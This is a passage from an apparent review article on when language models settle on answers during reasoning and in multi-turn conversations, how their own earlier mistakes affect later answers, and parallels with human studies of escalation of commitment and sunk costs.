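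A fixed preference for walking can't easily explain that response, because the same model reliably chose driving when it reasoned first. But the longer prompt also changed the model's role, style and background information, and most responses to it never mentioned where the car had to be. To isolate the effect of answering first, an experimenter would have to change only the order of the answer and the reasoning. Reasoning first also isn't enough by itself, since Qwen3-8B recommended walking every time when given the same ten-line prompt.

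### When the answer settles in longer reasoning

A model may settle on an answer partway through a long chain of thought, well before the reasoning ends. To track this, researchers cut the reasoning off at many points and make the model answer immediately at each one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between measuring whether the model can already give the correct answer and measuring whether its answer stays correct from then on.

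Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used forced answers and probes on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the reasoning written so far pointed to an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, probes and forced answers often revealed the final answer near the start, before Gemini could detect it in the text. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together, most clearly in R1. The models seem to have settled on answers to the easy questions early but worked out the hard ones as they wrote.

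The probes in this study combined activations from all the tokens so far. Probes that read a single token did little better than chance, so the answer isn't stored in one place throughout the reasoning. Some answers also change along the way. On a question about Python syntax, R1's text and the probe's prediction both leaned towards option B at first, then switched to C at the 38th step.

Probes can also detect the word a model is about to write rather than a decision it has made. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several possible answers, at points where Qwen3.5-4B was about to mention a wrong one. A probe identified the option the model was about to mention 97 percent of the time. A second probe, trained to predict the model's final answer from the same points, was right 22 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.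 When the researchers replaced the model's internal state with one from just before it mentioned a different option, the next option it mentioned changed in 70 percent of cases, but its final answer almost never changed.

The same researchers found the reverse in Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe predicted its final answer much better than the option it would mention next. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted its wrong answer 80 percent of the time and the correct one 12 percent. So some probes do detect an early lean towards the final answer, but each needs this check before anyone treats its output as a decision.

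Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to find the sentence after which the model's confidence rises most. If pᵢ is its confidence after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest value of

pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The rise was usually abrupt. In GPT-OSS 20B's responses to mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B, depending on the problem set, and after 43 to 68 percent in GPT-OSS 20B. The researchers kept only responses in which reasoning had clearly improved the answer, so these figures leave out questions the model could answer straight away.

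When researchers changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, GPT-OSS 20B kept 95 percent of its answers, compared with 61 percent when they changed a fifth of the numbers up to the boundary. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the first test kept the original derivation, while the second removed all the later text that might have corrected the errors. But it does show that the early reasoning mattered, so the model hadn't fixed these answers before it began. The boundary may also be the sentence in which the model first writes its answer, in which case the written answer could explain the stability afterwards.

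### Text written after the last change of mind

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, found that when they forced Qwen3-4B to answer at different points in its reasoning, its answer changed on only 32 percent of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Stopping early saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by 2 percent.

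A long stretch after the last change can arise even if the model never settles. Suppose a response has 100 sentences and the answer has a constant 2 percent chance of changing after each one. The expected number of sentences after the last change is

0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 42

In hindsight, the model would seem to have settled on its answer 42 sentences before the end, even though the answer was as likely to change in the last sentence as in the first. To show that an answer has settled, researchers need evidence that changes become rarer as the reasoning continues.

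In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS 20B move through a small grid described in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. As the model reasoned before each move, the researchers repeatedly forced it to choose a direction. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, with a median of 50.6 percent of the reasoning still to come. The chance that its preference would change by the next check fell from 13.3 percent in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9 percent in the last tenth. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 to 0.92, and it rose even when the researchers counted only points before the text first proposed a move.

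The preference changed six times on average before it settled, so the model was forming it during the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues then tested whether they could still overturn it by adding a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. When the model gave its first choice a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the second. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched 62.5 percent of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6 percent of cases. A steering vector produced the intended move in 3.6 percent of cases, no more than a random vector did.

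The added sentence had an obvious advantage, because the researchers forced a choice right after it, before the model could write anything to contradict it. In another test, they combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that fitted the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that fitted the prompt. The written reasoning clearly had a strong influence, though the model may have been relying on the description of the grid in that reasoning rather than on any commitment to a move.

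### Early certainty and early error

Settling early is harmless if the answer is right. *Reasoning Theater*, a probe study by the research company Goodfire, reports that stopping R1 once the probe was 95 percent confident saved 68 percent of its tokens on MMLU and kept 97 percent of its original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping early saved 33 percent with no loss of accuracy.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, 2026) examines wrong answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave to multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8 percent of them, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning, and in the rest it settled later. The paper gives no matching figure for correct answers, so these results don't show that settling early makes an error more likely.

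Before any reasoning, the correct option had a probability of 0.285 on average and the wrong one 0.268. After a quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead. The image and question hadn't changed, so the text in between must have reversed the order. This fits an effect of the written reasoning better than a fixed preference. The image still favoured the correct option at the end. Replacing it with a blank, blurred or unrelated picture lowered the correct option's probability more than the wrong one's.

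Pan and colleagues then kept the written reasoning unchanged but shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the image as it gave its final answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points across six models and five sets of questions. In at least some cases, the written reasoning had apparently kept the model from using visual evidence that it could still use once its attention was shifted.

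Early certainty can also accompany flawed reasoning when the answer is right. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, compared responses in which forced answers matched the final one from early on with responses in which agreement grew gradually. On commonsense questions, the first group averaged 0.47 logical flaws per response and the second 0.17, as counted by another model. Among responses with correct answers, divided at a slightly different point, 12.5 percent of the first group and 3.7 percent of the second contained a flaw. The difference was much smaller on graduate-level science questions, where the groups averaged 2.78 and 2.50 flaws per response.

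Some of those apparent flaws may be sound reasoning. In the paper's main example, the question asks what a man called James would not like. The model reasons that he would probably favour option D and answers A. Gai and colleagues count this answer as contradicting the reasoning, but ruling out D makes sense if the question asks what he would dislike.

### First impressions that prolong the reasoning

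Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *The First Impression Problem* that a wrong first impression can lengthen a model's chain of thought. They had three reasoning models give 64 immediate answers to each question and then one answer after normal reasoning. Responses were 21 to 43 percent longer for the half of the questions on which the immediate answers differed most from the reasoned one. If a model's first impression simply fixed its answer, a wrong impression should instead lead to a short, one-sided chain of thought.

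In one case, R1 initially put the number of r's in "strawberry" at two. It then counted three, but treated that count as a possible mistake and kept checking. On AIME 2024, the models' immediate answers were right at most 3 percent of the time, while their answers after reasoning were right 63 to 77 percent of the time. The immediate answers evidently didn't determine the final ones, but they may have made the models slower to settle on them.

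Harder questions could also cause both worse guesses and longer reasoning, so Dang and colleagues tried to change the model's initial impression directly. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on false statements about letter-counting questions it had guessed well. Its responses to those questions averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on false statements about other questions. For questions it had guessed badly, its responses averaged 412 tokens after training on the correct answers, compared with 601 after training on other questions.

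Removing the question from the context once the model had reached its first answer cut the remaining reasoning by 31 to 53 percent. Dang and colleagues think rereading the question revives the model's first impression. But the reasoning could also be shorter because the model has less to check its answer against without the question. On AIME 2025, the model's accuracy rose from 36.7 to 46.7 percent, which is only three more problems out of 30.

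### Separating a preference from an effect of words

After a model has written "No", a probe will probably detect a preference for "no" even if writing the word created that preference. To measure a prior preference, an experimenter has to probe the model before it generates the first token of its response.

The experimenter could then sort questions by the model's initial lean and have it continue each one from "Yes", "No" and a blank opening. Suppose the model leans strongly towards "no" on one question and gives that answer in 90 percent of runs with a blank opening, 92 percent after "No", and 87 percent after "Yes". Its initial preference then accounts for nearly all of the result. If the figures on an evenly balanced question are 50, 80 and 20 percent, the opening word has a large effect. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with hidden answers shows such an effect for one-letter answers,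 but it doesn't cover a model that reasons at length after its opening.

Steering could test the same thing on a single question. The experimenter would steer the model towards "yes" while it reads the prompt, stop steering before the response begins, and make the response open with "No". Whether the model then defends "No" or reasons its way back to "yes" would show whether the opening word or the steered preference had more influence. To confirm that steering had changed the model's lean, the experimenter could also force an answer without the "No" opening. Where steering has little effect, as in GPT-OSS 20B, the experimenter could instead reword the question until the model leans the other way.

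## Early answers in long conversations and tasks

People often tell a chatbot what they want over several messages. A model that gives a full answer to the first message has to guess the missing details, and its answer stays in the context while the user supplies the real ones. By the fifth message, the context may contain four of the model's own outdated answers.

### One instruction in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this hurts performance. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing a Python function or solving a grade-school maths problem, and split each one into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he builds 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then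 gives the other facts one message at a time. For most tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece came next and rewording it to fit. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out.

The 15 models scored 39 percent lower on average when the instruction was split across messages than when they received it all at once. (The paper also describes a fall from 90 to 65 percent, which would be a 28 percent loss, but its results table supports the 39 percent figure.) Listing the same pieces in a single message lowered scores by only about 5 percent, so dividing the instruction into pieces lost little information. The scores of the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 fell about as much as those of the other models. Spreading the instruction over just two messages was enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

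Each model attempted each instruction ten times. Its good runs (at the 90th percentile) scored 16 percent lower in conversation, but the gap between its good runs and its bad ones (at the 10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models often failed in one conversation and succeeded in another about the same problem. This pattern fits a chance early mistake shaping what followed better than it fits a fixed preference for a wrong answer, which would make a model fail every time. The simulated user's wording and the order of the pieces also varied between runs, which may account for some of the spread.

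### When the first full answer came

Laban and colleagues sorted the conversations by when the model first attempted a complete answer. They could do this only for programming and maths, because in the other tasks the models nearly always answered at once.

| First full answer came in | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
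| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

All 15 models scored lower in the first row than in the last. Laban and colleagues suggest that early solutions contain wrong assumptions, which conflict with what the user says later. But the models chose when to answer, so the table shows only a correlation, and difficulty could again explain it. The table combines two tasks, with average scores of roughly 49 for programming and 61 for maths, and models may answer programming questions earlier. Within a task, some harder problems may also have opening messages that invite a guess.

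The rule for ending a conversation may also contribute, because a conversation stops as soon as the model is right. If the fifths refer to the turns that took place, a correct first attempt always falls in the last fifth. But a model that answers early gets more attempts, which should raise its score. A controlled test would have to set when the model answers, for example by rewarding it for abstaining until it has enough information.

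The models' final answers may include code left over from earlier attempts. Correct programs were 27 percent longer when the instruction was split across a conversation than when it was given all at once (850 characters compared with 668). Since the models solved fewer problems in conversation, the ones they solved were probably easier, which should have made the programs shorter. Leftover code would explain the extra length.

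### What the user's silence means

In February 2026, Liu, Zhu and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. The simulated users never tell the model that it is wrong. They just add the next fact, which the model may take as a sign that its last answer was acceptable. Liu and colleagues also consider the early guess reasonable, because developers train models to be helpful and penalise them for evasive replies. In their view, the model can solve the problem but has misunderstood what the user wants.

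Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. On four of the original tasks, this raised the average score from 53.6 to 73.9 percent for GPT-4o-mini, from 48.5 to 72.6 for GPT-5.2, and from 60.8 to 81.9 for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2. These gains recovered 55 to 62 percent of what each model had lost. A memory system that retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5, so forgetting probably explains little of the loss.

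However, the rewriting also removes the assistant's earlier answers. One of the mediator's rules is to use only details from the user and ignore the AI's responses. The gain could therefore come from a clearer request, from the absence of old answers, or from both.

Laban and colleagues had already tested a clearer request with the old answers still in place. At the end of the split conversation, the user restated every piece in one message and the model tried again. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces in one message with no earlier conversation. Restating the request recovered 17.5 of the 31.8 missing points, leaving a loss of 14.3 even though the last message contained everything the model needed. For GPT-4o-mini, it recovered 16.1 points and left a loss of 17.9. The earlier conversation must account for most of this remaining loss,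 through the model's old answers, the extra length, or the scattered user messages.

The reverse test keeps the user's messages as they are and deletes the model's replies. It resembles the comparison of visible and hidden first answers, but over a whole conversation. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the expected result as an inequality:

P(correct | user's messages and model's replies) < P(correct | user's messages)

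The paper cites earlier work in which deleting the model's replies recovered much of the lost accuracy. This is evidence that the replies do harm, but it doesn't refute Liu and colleagues, because once the replies are gone, the user's silence can no longer look like approval of them.

Conversations in which users object are a better test. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined 150 real conversations and found that models relied too heavily on their own past responses in about 14 percent of turns. Most often, the model kept to the content or style of an earlier response even though the user had tried to correct it or add details. Because the user had spoken up in those cases, the model can't have been misreading silence. The 14 percent is a rough estimate because Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the turns and the researchers checked only some of those it flagged.

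### The same wrong answer, one to ten times

*Pigeonholing* removes the problem of missing information by giving the model the complete question every time. The context contains the question, a wrong answer in the model's own turn, the same question again, and so on. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers picked the wrong answer at random, so it was often not the mistake the model would have made. The table gives average accuracy over six tests of knowledge, science and social reasoning:

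| Model | No mistake | One mistake in its own turns | Five mistakes in its own turns | One mistake in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 15.7% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 49.3% | 50.0% |

The paper reports these losses as 10 to 42 percent of the original accuracy after one mistake and 24 to 62 percent after five. In percentage points, the losses are 6 to 17 after one mistake and 16 to 25 after five.

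On graduate-level science questions with four options, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 41 percent to 15 percent after five mistakes. Guessing would have scored 25 percent, so the planted answer must have attracted the model rather than merely confused it. Across seven models, the planted answer made up 45 to 87 percent of wrong answers after two copies of it and 65 to 94 percent after five. The share exceeded 75 percent in every model only after ten copies.

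The paper uses "a rise in confidence" to mean a drop in variety among repeated answers. The models did not report being more certain, and were not asked to. The paper measures variety as entropy, which is 2 bits when a model spreads its answers evenly over four options and 0 when it always gives the same one. In Qwen2.5-7B, entropy fell from 0.58 to 0.09 after two copies of a planted wrong answer and to 0.02 after five. It fell in much the same way when the planted answer was correct.

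In all three models in the table, one mistake from the user did more harm than one in the model's own turn. Results for larger models were mixed. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 84.6 to 79.3 percent after two mistakes of its own and to 68.6 percent after a wrong suggestion from the user, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost slightly more after their own mistakes than after the user's suggestion. On 56 controversial claims, the three larger models reversed their usual position in 28 percent of responses when the opposite position appeared in their own turns, and in 18 percent when the user took it. The user's suggestion was part of the last message, while the model's mistakes came earlier and appeared twice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who made the mistake.

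The researchers then trained the three small models on prompts with planted mistakes, rewarding correct answers. With three mistakes planted in its own turns, Gemma 2 2B averaged 63 percent on the social reasoning tests after this training and 25 percent after ordinary training. Qwen3-4B gained nothing on the other three tests. The benefit was much smaller when the models made their own mistakes over three attempts at graduate-level science questions, at 1 point in the two Qwen models and 8 in Gemma. Learning to ignore a planted mistake returns a model to its normal ability, which doesn't help on questions it can't answer even without the mistake.

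### Errors in earlier steps of a long task

A model's earlier mistakes can lower its accuracy even when it has to give a new answer every time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most models did a single step almost perfectly, but even Qwen3-32B made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

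To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They judged each step by itself, so a model that correctly adds 12 to a wrong total gets credit for the step. Even when every past answer was correct, models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of the long context. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because developers train models to predict text, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

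Larger models handled long tasks better, but not errors in their earlier answers. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the history contained more errors. Turning on reasoning mode, so that the models reasoned before each answer, kept Qwen3 models equally accurate even when every past answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Step-by-step prompting did not remove the effect of past errors in models that weren't trained to reason this way.

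This is compatible with the results from the split conversations, where reasoning models did no better than others, because the running-total task gives the model everything it needs at every turn. A model that answers early in a split conversation has to invent missing facts that it can't work out by reasoning.

Sinha and colleagues also limited how much of the history the model could see. Gemma 3 12B kept the total accurately for longer as they reduced the number of recent turns it could see. This works because the latest total summarises everything before it, which the latest turn of a conversation rarely does. Telling models to recheck the total at each turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

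The same pattern may affect agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed agent runs and judged that between 20 and 48 percent of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. In one failure, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. They relied on reading the records and did not compare these runs with runs that had an error-free history.

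### Defending, copying and expecting errors

A model that gives a wrong answer after an earlier mistake may be defending the earlier answer, copying it, or continuing a record in which errors are normal. As with the question about 91 and its divisors, a follow-up question can distinguish these explanations if each leads to a different reply. Suppose the context contains the model's claim that a train leaving at 14:00 on a three-hour journey arrives at 18:00, and the user then asks when the train would arrive if it left two hours later.

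| Reply | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 19:00 (correct) | The model worked out the time afresh |
| 20:00 | It accepted its earlier answer and built on it |
| 18:00 | It copied its earlier answer |
| Various other times | Errors in the history made it less accurate in general |

The experimenter would need to collect many replies and, for comparison, ask the same question after a correct history. Asking an unrelated question after the wrong history would further test the last explanation, because only a general expectation of errors should lower accuracy on that question. A reply of 20:00 shows that the model relied on its earlier answer, but not that it would defend it. To test that, the user could question the 18:00 arrival. If the model defends that time, it has to add a false claim, such as that the journey takes four hours.

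None of the experiments above includes all of these comparisons. In the running-total task, copying an old total is rarely the right reply, and replies that build on a wrong total still get credit. The loss of accuracy therefore best fits a general expectation of errors, and it can't be a defence of any particular answer.

*Pigeonholing* repeats the same question, so a model would give the same reply whether it was copying its earlier answer or defending it. The paper's results on open-ended questions, such as whether people would buy a pill that promises a flat stomach in three days, favour copying as the explanation. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49 different replies in 50 attempts at each question, but only 8 after it had seen one of its replies five times. The user hadn't challenged the earlier reply, so the model had no reason to defend it.

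*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) also supplies the full problem, then adds a model turn that gives a wrong number as the result of a "checked calculation". The user then asks for the final answer. A model that repeats the wrong number might be copying or defending it, but it might also be reasonably relying on a calculation described as checked.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gives a clear example of a model building on an earlier value. Qwen3-8B had to number a long series of records, and without interference it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own past lines. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, still adding one correctly at each step. The task required it to continue from its previous line, so this isn't evidence that it was defending its earlier answer. A reminder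 of the true count before every later message corrected all 20 runs within two steps. In another experiment, where irrelevant text had thrown the count off, a single reminder kept it correct to the end in only 4 of 15 runs.

Experiments that plant mistakes may also overstate how often models repeat their own mistakes. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) found that once a failed move was on record, the chance of repeating it no longer depended on the probability the model had given it beforehand. The record made a model more likely to play moves it would otherwise rarely have chosen. When the mistake was one the model was already likely to make, keeping it on record led to fewer repeats than deleting it, though the model still repeated many of these mistakes. The record in this study showed that the move had failed, whereas the user in *Pigeonholing* gave no feedback.

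### Editing the history

If old answers do harm, the simplest remedy is to remove them. Laban and colleagues advise users who get stuck to have the model collect everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested a fresh start on small coding models. The models scored 6.1 points lower with their own failed program in context than when they tried again without it. Adding two correct programs from other tasks did not lower scores, so the extra text did not explain the drop. But a better control would be someone else's failed attempt at the same problem, since the added programs were correct and solved other problems. The drop disappeared in the largest model tested, which had 7 billion parameters.

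Deleting a failed attempt also deletes what the model could have learned from it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) makes this point about small agents that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Telling them not to repeat the call doesn't solve the problem, so the paper's method blocks the model from generating that exact call again but keeps the record of the failure.

An agent's error may also exist outside the conversation, such as a wrong price it saved in a database. If someone removes the mistake from the agent's history, the wrong price is still in the database and the agent has no reason to look for it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that cleaning the history does harm in this situation.

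A more selective method tries to find the mistaken step and keep the rest. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) give the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that records the opposite. The user rejects the flight it proposes, but the rejection doesn't reveal which recorded requirement is wrong. The method gives each requirement i a score:

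cᵢ = sum of b(x) over all options x that requirement i rules out

Here b(x) is the estimated probability that the user wants option x, given the whole conversation and the rejection. If flights after 6 p.m. have a combined probability of 0.7, the requirement that excludes them scores 0.7. The software deletes requirements with high scores, asks the user about those with middling scores, and keeps those with low scores.

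In free-form conversations on four subjects, this method reduced the number of extra exchanges needed to reach the right answer by 46 to 79 percent compared with the best alternative. It requires a list of possible answers and a user who rejects the wrong one. The simulated users in the split conversations never rejected a wrong answer, so the method could not have been used there.

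## Experiments on why people stick to failing decisions

People also hold on to earlier choices after the evidence has turned against them. Like researchers who study language models, psychologists who study this have to work out whether someone stays with a losing option because they chose it or because they preferred it all along. They call the behaviour escalation of commitment, which means continuing or increasing investment in a failing course of action that one chose. The term goes back to an experiment that the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976.

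### Ten million dollars, then twenty million

Staw had business students play an executive at a company with falling profits. The company had an extra $10 million for research and development, and each student had to give all of it to one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. The student then read the results for the next five years. In half the cases the chosen division had kept losing money while the other had recovered, and in the other half the reverse had happened. The student then had another $20 million to split between the divisions in any proportion.

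Other students read that someone else had made the first decision, saw the same kinds of results, and divided the $20 million. Staw therefore had four groups, which differed in whether students were personally responsible for the first decision and whether its results were good or bad.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice put 64.8 percent of the new money (about $13.0 million) into their original division after bad results and 46.0 percent (about $9.2 million) after good ones. Students who had inherited the decision gave that division a little under half in both cases.

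The two groups that saw bad results differed in who had chosen the failing division. The division had already received $10 million in both cases, so the money already spent can't explain why the students who had chosen it themselves invested more.

The responsible students in this experiment both made the first decision and wrote a short justification of it, so the effect could come from the choice, the written justification, or both. Armstrong and colleagues add that the students had too little information to work out which division would earn more in future. Staw's result therefore shows that responsibility changed the later decision, but not that it made that decision worse.

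### Self-justification or preference

Staw, and later the psychologist Joel Brockner, explained the result as self-justification. Withdrawing the money would mean admitting that the first decision was a mistake, so people invest more in the hope of proving it right.

Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, offer a simpler explanation. Nearly everyone in the responsible group prefers the chosen division, which is why they chose it. The group that inherits the decision is mixed, since some of its members would have picked the other division. Suppose people put 65 percent of the money into a division they like and 35 percent into one they don't. If half the inheriting group likes the chosen division, that group will average 50 percent and the responsible group 65. The experiment would then show a 15-point effect of responsibility, even though making the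 choice changed nobody's preference.

In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that people who had inherited a decision they agreed with reinvested about as much as people who had made it themselves. Responsibility had no further effect once the researchers accounted for preferences. This parallels the common-cause explanation for a model's early answer, in which the same underlying tendency produces both the answer and the later reasoning that supports it.

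Self-justification could still play a part. Making a choice might strengthen a person's preference for it, and if so, a comparison that holds preference constant would hide some of the effect of choosing. An experiment would avoid this problem if it assigned choices at random and made people believe the choices were their own.

### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that can't be recovered. In standard economics, it should not affect later decisions, because they can't change it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether people ignore sunk costs.

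In Arkes and Blumer's best-known question, the reader is the president of an airline company that has put $10 million into developing a plane that radar can't detect. The project is 90 percent complete when a competitor starts selling a plane that is faster and cheaper. The reader must decide whether to spend the last 10 percent of the funds. In a second version, nobody has started the project, and an employee proposes spending the last $1 million of the research budget on it. Arkes and Blumer also wrote versions about "Acme Airlines", in which the reader has no role. The table shows how many people wanted to spend the money.

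| | Project 90 percent complete | Project not started |
|---|---|---|
| Reader is the president | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Company described from outside | 37 of 58 (64%) | 2 of 37 (5%) |

The earlier spending made a very large difference even for readers with no connection to the company. Arkes and Blumer took the drop from 85 percent among readers in the president's role to 64 percent among outsiders as some evidence that personal involvement strengthens the effect. But the presidents were also more willing than outsiders to build the plane when nothing had been spent. Earlier spending multiplied the odds of a yes (the number who said yes divided by the number who said no) by about 29 for presidents and 31 for outsiders. On that measure, involvement made people more willing to spend in general but left the effect of sunk costs almost unchanged.

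Arkes and Blumer also asked people to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The average was 41 for the nearly finished plane and 34 for the one not yet started. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or people raised it because they had decided to continue.

One of their experiments used real money. When 60 people came to buy season tickets at a university theatre, the seller randomly charged each of them $15 (the full price), $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Because the prices were random, keener theatregoers could not have chosen to pay more. The evidence is still fairly weak, because the final groups had only 17 to 19 people each, the larger discount had no more effect than the smaller one, and the difference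 was no longer statistically significant over the last five plays.

Another of Arkes and Blumer's examples may not involve sunk costs. They asked people to imagine having bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin for the same weekend, and expecting to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 people, 33 chose Michigan, apparently to avoid wasting the larger sum. When other people were told they had won a free trip and could pick either one, 44 of 86 still chose Michigan. This second group had paid nothing, so they may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

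Arkes and Blumer think people continue with failing decisions because stopping would look wasteful. In support, they asked people to imagine having cooked two identical TV dinners, bought for $3 and $5, and being able to eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one. The choice involved no failing decision to defend, and the meal was the same either way.

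People even stick with things because of what someone else invested in them. Christopher Olivola (2018) found that people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake if another person had spent time and money on it. Personal pride does not explain this well. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a clearly better one, and 23 percent refused. About a third of this effect came from the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it.

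### A choice between losses

Glen Whyte, who studies decision-making in organisations, argued that people escalate because of how the decision looks to them. After a failed investment, stopping means accepting a certain loss, while continuing offers some chance of getting the money back. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. People should therefore be more willing to take a risk to escape a loss than to make a gain.

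Suppose the pain of losing x million dollars is √x. A company has lost $9 million and can spend another $7 million on a 30 percent chance of recovering all $16 million:

pain of stopping = √9 = 3

expected pain of continuing = 0.7 × √16 = 2.8

Continuing hurts less than stopping, even though its expected loss is 0.7 × $16 million = $11.2 million, more than the $9 million already lost. The calculation doesn't depend on who made the first investment. In an experiment published in 1993, Whyte found that people did persist with failing projects they had no responsibility for, as Arkes and Blumer's readers did with Acme's plane.

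Framing can explain those results, but it can't by itself explain Staw's main one. The students who had made the first decision faced the same losses as those who inherited it, yet the two groups acted differently. One possible reason is that the students who had made the decision felt more strongly that the loss was their own.

### Nearly finished projects

The radar-blank plane was 90 percent complete as well as expensive, so people might have chosen to fund it because they wanted to finish it. Arkes and Blumer tried to rule out another explanation, that people turned down the $1 million project because they thought such a cheap plane would be inferior. They raised its price to $10 million, and again only 10 of 60 people wanted to build it.

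The two situations still differ. The president with the nearly finished project can get a $10 million plane for another $1 million, while in the comparison versions $1 million buys a $1 million plane and $10 million buys a $10 million one. Someone who ignored the money already spent might therefore still finish the project, if the plane could be sold at all against a better and cheaper rival.

Donald Conlon and Howard Garland (1993) varied how much a company had spent independently of how much of the project it had completed. Participants were more willing to continue when the project was closer to completion, while the amount spent had little effect. Part of what looks like loyalty to an old decision may therefore be attention to how little work remains. This is often sensible, since in economic theory the decision to continue should depend on the remaining cost.

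### How well the results replicate

In 2012 Sleesman and colleagues published a meta-analysis that statistically pooled earlier studies on what causes escalation. A pooled average can be too high if journals tend to publish successful experiments, so it is useful to check it against repeats of the original experiment. Those repeats have produced mixed results.

Armstrong and colleagues used Staw's materials but changed the investment from research to advertising or product design. In seven comparisons with 365 students in total, participants reinvested an average of 54.1 percent after bad results and about 55.2 percent after good ones. In five of the seven, they reinvested more after good results, the opposite of what Staw found. In an earlier replication by Singer and Singer, which kept the research setting, 96 people reinvested 46 percent after bad results, compared with 64.8 percent in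 Staw's study.

These experiments cast doubt on the claim that people invest more after failure than after success, but they don't test the effect of responsibility, because every participant had made the first decision. People who made the first decision could invest equally after good and bad results and still invest more after bad results than people who inherited the decision.

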